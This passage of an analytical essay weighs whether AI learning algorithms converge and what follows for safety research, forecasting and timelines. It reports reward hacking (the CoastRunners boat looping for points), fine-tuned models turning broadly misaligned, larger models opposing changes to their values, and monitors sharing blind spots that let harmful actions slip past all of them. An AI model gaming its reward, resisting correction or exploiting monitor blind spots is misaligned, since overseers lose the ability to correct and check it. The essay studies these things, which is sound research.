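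All these models were fine-tuned from the same original model, so their similarity is closer to homology than to convergence. Nadaf found that some of the shared structure was there before the fine-tuning. He gave a model that had not been fine-tuned the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its activity differed. Blocking this difference throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, although it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Adding the difference to the model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

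The resemblance also depends on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned copies of one model on different datasets. The directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the average for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The copy trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction from it lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

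These two copies had the same learning algorithm and the same starting weights, but a repair based on one made the other worse. Nadaf also cites an attempt to reproduce the effect in 12 openly available models, only two of which showed consistent misalignment.

### Passing on a preference through numbers

Another set of experiments shows how much a model's starting point matters. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names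 cats much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only if the teacher and student started as the same model or closely matched ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. After Qwen was trained on numbers from an OLMo model that favored tigers, the rate at which it named tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. In the other direction, OLMo's rate fell from 11.3% to 6.2%.

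Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that preferences can pass between models with different starting points, but usually much more weakly than between models with the same one. They counted a run as a success if the student model became more likely to name the teacher model's preferred animal than every student in a comparison group.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical increase in successful runs |
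|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

The gap largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from lists of numbers. These probabilities contain much more information, including how likely the teacher was to name the animal.

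Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues found that it could persist even then. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments like these can't show whether a student has come to like owls or its concept of an owl is merely more active.

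All these models learned by gradient descent. If that were enough to make them store preferences in the same way, number lists should have worked about as well between different models as between copies of one model.

### Whether models' values are growing more alike

The best evidence for Cannell's view comes from surveys of language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used the choices to estimate each outcome's utility, or how much the model favoured it. Their formula gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², because models don't always choose consistently. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

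Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

More capable models tended to have more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. That would support Cannell's point about human culture, but it wouldn't show that the learning algorithm caused the similarity.

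In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found even stronger agreement. They gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit. Each option expressed one of ten values, such as security or tradition, and they counted how often each model chose each value. The correlation between these counts was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 people who answered similar questions, correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

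Some of the difference between people is noise. Each person answered only about 107 scored questions, so a value that someone chooses 10% of the time could easily vary by three percentage points by chance. For most of the models, which answered 15,000, the variation would be about a quarter of a point. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between people. They were all born and living in the United States, and presumably all had the same learning algorithm, so a shared algorithm and a largely shared culture don't seem to be enough to give people the same values.

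Models with similar totals can also disagree on individual dilemmas. Two models might each choose honesty in five of ten dilemmas, but never in the same one. This may help explain why a 2025 study by Sachdeva, which *Institutional AI* (2026) cites, found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit.

Models can also rank values in the same order without having strong preferences. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine companies chose between acts related to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity came last for every model, and authority came first for eight. But the average ratings were so close that a typical act related to authority would be chosen over a typical act related to sanctity only about 57% of the time.

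Context also affects a model's preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put similar choices to five models within tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of each model's preferences stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which it traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a model that treated 10 lives in one region as worth one life in another might treat 4 or 25 as worth one if it was writing something else.

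Much of the agreement among models probably comes from their developers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. The larger commercial models formed a tight cluster outside the normal human range, while smaller open models were more scattered. The researchers attribute the cluster to companies training models to be stable, controllable tools. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) found that 23 leading models chose honesty over autonomy 98% of the time but were evenly split between safety and honesty. In five of six model families, newer versions gave autonomy less weight than older ones.

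Models can differ a lot on matters that companies have less reason to care about. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the travel destinations chosen by three models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and found correlations close to zero between their choices.

Cannell was right that AI trained on human text would be familiar in many ways. But today's models share an algorithm, much of their data and many of their developers' aims, so surveys can't show which of these makes their values similar. A better test would keep the learning algorithm fixed, vary the reward function and the data, and measure which changes affected the models' values most. The OpenAI bug was a small, accidental version of this test, in which changing the reward made an enormous difference.

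### Which failures we could predict

A learner that is good at raising its score will tend to exploit flaws in how people calculate the score. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and crashing, and it never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

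We can expect this kind of failure from any reinforcement learner, whatever its algorithm. If future AI shared a learning algorithm with current systems, researchers might also be able to predict which flaws it would find first and whether cheating at one task would spread to others. In a 2025 study described by Nadaf, Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating. The models became broadly misaligned when the examples covered many kinds of task. When the examples were all about programming, the models still cheated but showed almost no broader misalignment.

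Li and colleagues could predict where bad behaviour would spread. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how close its representations of 822 test questions were to its representations of the training data. The closer a question was, the worse the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. But they needed the original model and the harmful data to make this prediction, so knowing the learning algorithm wouldn't have been enough.

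Instrumental convergence also predicts that an agent will resist expected changes to its goals, because afterwards it would do less to achieve what it wants now. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were indeed more opposed to future changes in their values. But larger models were no keener than smaller ones on gaining power peacefully, and they were more averse to gaining it by force. Both results come from hypothetical questions. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the values models said they held and the ones they chose in dilemmas, so we shouldn't rely much on either result.

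It would be much harder to predict an AI's particular values, even if it had been designed to help us. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants people to have as much power over their future as possible. It might discover that contracts enforced by software help people cooperate better than trust and friendship do, and then remove our desire for friends. Cannell replies that a well-designed AI would also learn what people enjoy in the short term, and that its idea of humanity would be too conservative for it to change us that much. Those safeguards might work, but somebody would have to build them into the AI's goals. One AI might have them and another might not, and studying the learning algorithm they shared wouldn't tell us which one did.

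## What to forecast and prepare under each answer

Safety researchers have to choose which systems to study before anyone knows how many learning algorithms would work. The table sets out three cases. "One algorithm" means that any substantially different algorithm would need at least a hundred times as much computation.

| Case | How general AI would arrive | Safety research that would carry over | What would show we are in this case |
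|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm, already in use | Through bigger and better-trained versions of today's models | Most work on how today's models learn, and some on what they learn | Today's kind of model runs long, open-ended projects alone, and every serious rival fails or turns out to learn the same way |
| One algorithm, not yet found | Perhaps suddenly, from a small group | Studies of brains, and tests that work on any learner | Today's kind of model stalls despite more computing, and a new learner overtakes it with far less |
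| Many workable algorithms | Through whichever design gets enough money and effort first, with successors that may be quite different | General theory and, for a while, work on the leading design | Learners with substantially different procedures reach similar abilities at similar cost |

### One algorithm, already in use

If language models already have the algorithm, experiments on them are direct evidence about later systems. Researchers can roughly estimate how well their tools will carry over by building a tool for one model and trying it on another.

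One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept, such as legal language. In 2025 Alan Chen and colleagues used a simple formula to convert the activity of a small language model into that of a larger one from the same family. Starting from the small model's features roughly halved the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder for the large one. The same year, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues transferred steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. In experiments on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, directions from smaller models could make larger ones refuse harmful requests or ignore hidden triggers.

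Some translation also works between model families. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a text into a list of numbers. The researchers learned to convert one model's lists into another's without any examples of the same text processed by both models. The converted lists had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own lists.

But all these methods need access to the new model to learn the translation, so researchers can't finish the work before the model exists. The tools can also be unreliable on a single model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that the autoencoders shared about 30% of their features. The fine-tuning experiments on bad medical advice also showed that a repair taken from one copy of a model can make another copy worse. So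 even in this case, researchers should expect their methods to carry over better than their finished tools.

Sameness also has a drawback, in that models make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they had different architectures and came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that errors grow more alike as models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

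This matters because developers use some models to monitor others. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of harmful actions. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss about 5%, or 50 times as many. Adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot would hardly help.

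Shared training text could cause correlated errors as easily as a shared algorithm could, so these errors don't show which case we are in. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is shared text, developers could train monitors on different data.

### One algorithm, not yet found

Byrnes expects this case. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a brain-like AI could learn to work at human level and speed on about one gaming graphics card. Once the new design did anything impressive, he thinks it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to become far better than people at nearly everything. The scenario *AI 2027* puts that work at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects this change to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run is enough.

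This is because Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would learn differently from a language model. Language models quickly become useful by imitating human text, but he thinks it is hard to get them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language, so most of the research would go into getting it to do anything useful. After that, the method that brought it to human level could take it further, much as AlphaZero went from beginner to superhuman at chess using the same procedure throughout.

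Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found it by citing the Riemann hypothesis and some simple inventions that people could have made much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He concedes that such cases are rare among technologies that could be extremely profitable. I find these examples weak because suitcases never had thousands of well-paid researchers working on them. His example of causal inference is better, since statisticians were confused about it for decades before Judea Pearl and others developed a clear framework. The faster Fourier transform is an even better example because experts missed it for much longer.

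A stronger objection, from a commenter on the post, is that the new design will first appear in an inefficient form. It might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain, so a company with a large data centre would get it working first, perhaps combined with a language model. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

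The commenter also estimates that in Go, going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) might take 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, the commenter expects each tenfold increase in computing to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top human experts. At that rate, the same 5.5-deviation gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

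Byrnes argues that anyone who expects slow progress has to identify a bottleneck that would hold back an already impressive design. Inefficiency seems plausible to me, since early versions of most technologies are inefficient. Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have published 100,000 papers on the brain's details, which would help engineers improve a rough copy quickly. That might work, but nobody has yet managed to produce a rough copy from those papers.

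If Byrnes is right, controls on large data centres would do little, because tens of thousands of people could train the new AI. Limits based on today's measurements might fail too. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies set shared safety standards using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A learner that didn't start by predicting text might have no comparable score.

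Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out alignment methods and ways to test AI in isolation before the new design looks important. He studies brains for this reason, since they are available now. He doesn't expect the new AI to do this work, because by the time it could help much with alignment, inventing superintelligence would be easier for it.

### Many workable algorithms

If many algorithms would work, the first general AI will probably use whichever one attracted the most investment. Knowing how it works wouldn't tell us much about the next one. A company might switch designs because of a new kind of chip, or because a researcher found something cheaper.

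Some safety work would still apply if AI developers switched to a different algorithm. For example, the method for extracting a world model from an agent's choices applies to any architecture. Limiting what an AI can access also works even if we don't know how it learns. But general methods tend to give less detail. We might learn that an agent has an accurate model of a power station without learning whether it plans to sabotage the station.

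Whether to study the leading design depends on how likely it is to stay in the lead. Suppose a project on that design is worth 10 units if general AI uses the design and nothing otherwise, while a project on general theory is worth 3 units either way. The specific project is the better choice if there is more than a 30% chance that general AI will use the design. So it can make sense to study language models even if we think something else will probably replace them.

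The specific project may also remain useful after a switch. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in an LSTM-type network that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. Transformers soon replaced that kind of network, and in 2023 Curt Tigges and colleagues found a direction in transformers that did much the same job. This is only a mild test, however, because both kinds of network learned by gradient descent. Researchers could test a bigger change by training networks with learning rules such as prospective configuration and seeing how well their existing tools work on them.

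### Whether there is a sharp threshold

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, thinks a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. A system without it needs outside feedback, such as trial and error, to cope with anything new, while a system with it can invent its own concepts and build further concepts from them. Ruthenis compares gaining general intelligence to crossing the threshold beyond which a computer can run any program, and expects an AI's ability to jump sharply when it does so.

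His evidence is that people seem able to understand anything they study. If intelligence were only a collection of special skills, he would expect octopuses to benefit from doing things we could never explain. Instead, we can always eventually work out what an animal is doing. This evidence is weak because we can't easily notice what we are unable to understand.

Cannell replies that nothing in the human brain's design is new except its scale, and that the sharp change in our history came from language and culture, which let each person learn from many lifetimes of experience instead of one. Cannell argues that this can happen only once, and that AI won't repeat it because it already learns from our accumulated knowledge.

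Cannell and Ruthenis are partly talking about different things. Cannell means the learning algorithm, while Ruthenis means the procedures that a trained model acquires. Ruthenis accepts that the learning algorithm may be simple, and argues that with enough scale and the right training it suddenly produces a general way of thinking. Both could be right. In that case, even if we already had the one algorithm, the results of safety tests on models below the threshold for general thinking might not apply to models above it.

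Steady improvement can also look like a threshold. A commenter illustrates this with the series 1 + r + r² + ..., where r can be read as the average number of further ideas each idea leads to. The total is 1/(1 − r), so it is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the total becomes infinite. This change is easier to foresee by measuring r than by measuring only the total.

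Experiments on small networks give some hope of measuring r. When these networks learn modular addition, they often memorise the examples and then, much later, suddenly start getting new sums right. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked inside one and found that the general procedure had been forming gradually before the network's scores on new sums jumped.

Ruthenis doubts that behaviour alone would give a warning. We could train an AI on everything known up to some date and see whether it made later discoveries, but small discoveries might only combine existing ideas, and most people couldn't make large ones either. In 2026, AI proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for more than a century, but it didn't suddenly become able to do everything else. Either AI has crossed the threshold and the jump was milder than Ruthenis expected, or great mathematics doesn't require crossing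 it. Either way, the threshold is less useful for forecasting.

### When it might arrive

Cannell puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%, mainly because of hardware. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimates that a brain does the equivalent of up to 10^16 ordinary chip operations a second. Over 32 years, or a billion seconds, that comes to 10^25 operations. Allowing for differences between brains and chips, he estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Byrnes's guess, a thousandth of what GPT-4 used, is about 2 × 10^22, so Cannell's estimate is 50 to 5,000 times as high.

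Cannell thinks software catches up quickly once the hardware exists. Video game programmers, for example, soon learned to use each new console fully. He considers a sudden leap of many orders of magnitude in software efficiency unlikely, because evolution and engineers have already searched widely and found similar solutions. This argument relies on convergence, so it is only as strong as the evidence from brains and rediscovered algorithms.

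GPT-4 was already within the range of Cannell's hardware estimate in 2023, when he called it "proto-AGI". If the estimate was right, the missing pieces since then have mostly been software or training, and hardware trends are a poor guide to when those will arrive.

Byrnes said in June 2025 that the next kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. His estimate depends on how long researchers take to find the missing ideas, which he admits nobody knows. He notes that only five years separated the first large language models from GPT-4, but doubts that researchers are close enough to build the next kind of AI in less than five years.

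An AGI in 2031 would fit both forecasts, so we might not learn much from the date alone. A language model that could found and run a large company in 2028 would fit Cannell's forecast and refute Byrnes's view of language models. If there were still no AGI in 2040, that would count against Cannell's forecast but not Byrnes's.

Recent progress has been unusually fast. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these losses for the AI evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

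A new learning algorithm could cause a break like this, but so could several more ordinary causes. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used two years of research and spare computing power all at once. The old rate may also have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement.

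Large gains don't require a new algorithm. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. They used less than a millionth of GPT-4's compute, however, and warn that data quality may matter less at larger scales.

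Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Progress on broader measures of ability sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links this acceleration to reasoning models, which use more reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning before answering. One of its four measures, a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

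According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with steady progress before and after each change. Both speedups may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. Reinforcement learning at that scale would be a better version of the approach Gietelink Oldenziel already considers the solution, so this explanation fits the first case slightly better than the second.

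The acceleration should still shorten Byrnes's timeline, because AI can help look for missing ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research. He now expects AI to automate that research sooner, but thinks a runaway acceleration is only moderately more likely than before, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. If the missing algorithm exists, thousands of capable AI researchers seem likely to find it in less than 25 years.

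Companies could test more directly whether their progress comes from a new algorithm by training small models with their 2024 and 2026 methods on the same data, using several amounts of compute. If the new method were better by the same factor each time, it would probably be an improved version of the old one. If its advantage grew with compute, the algorithm might still not be new, because the switch from LSTMs to transformers had that effect without replacing gradient descent. Companies could then check whether findings about how the old models learn also hold for the new ones.
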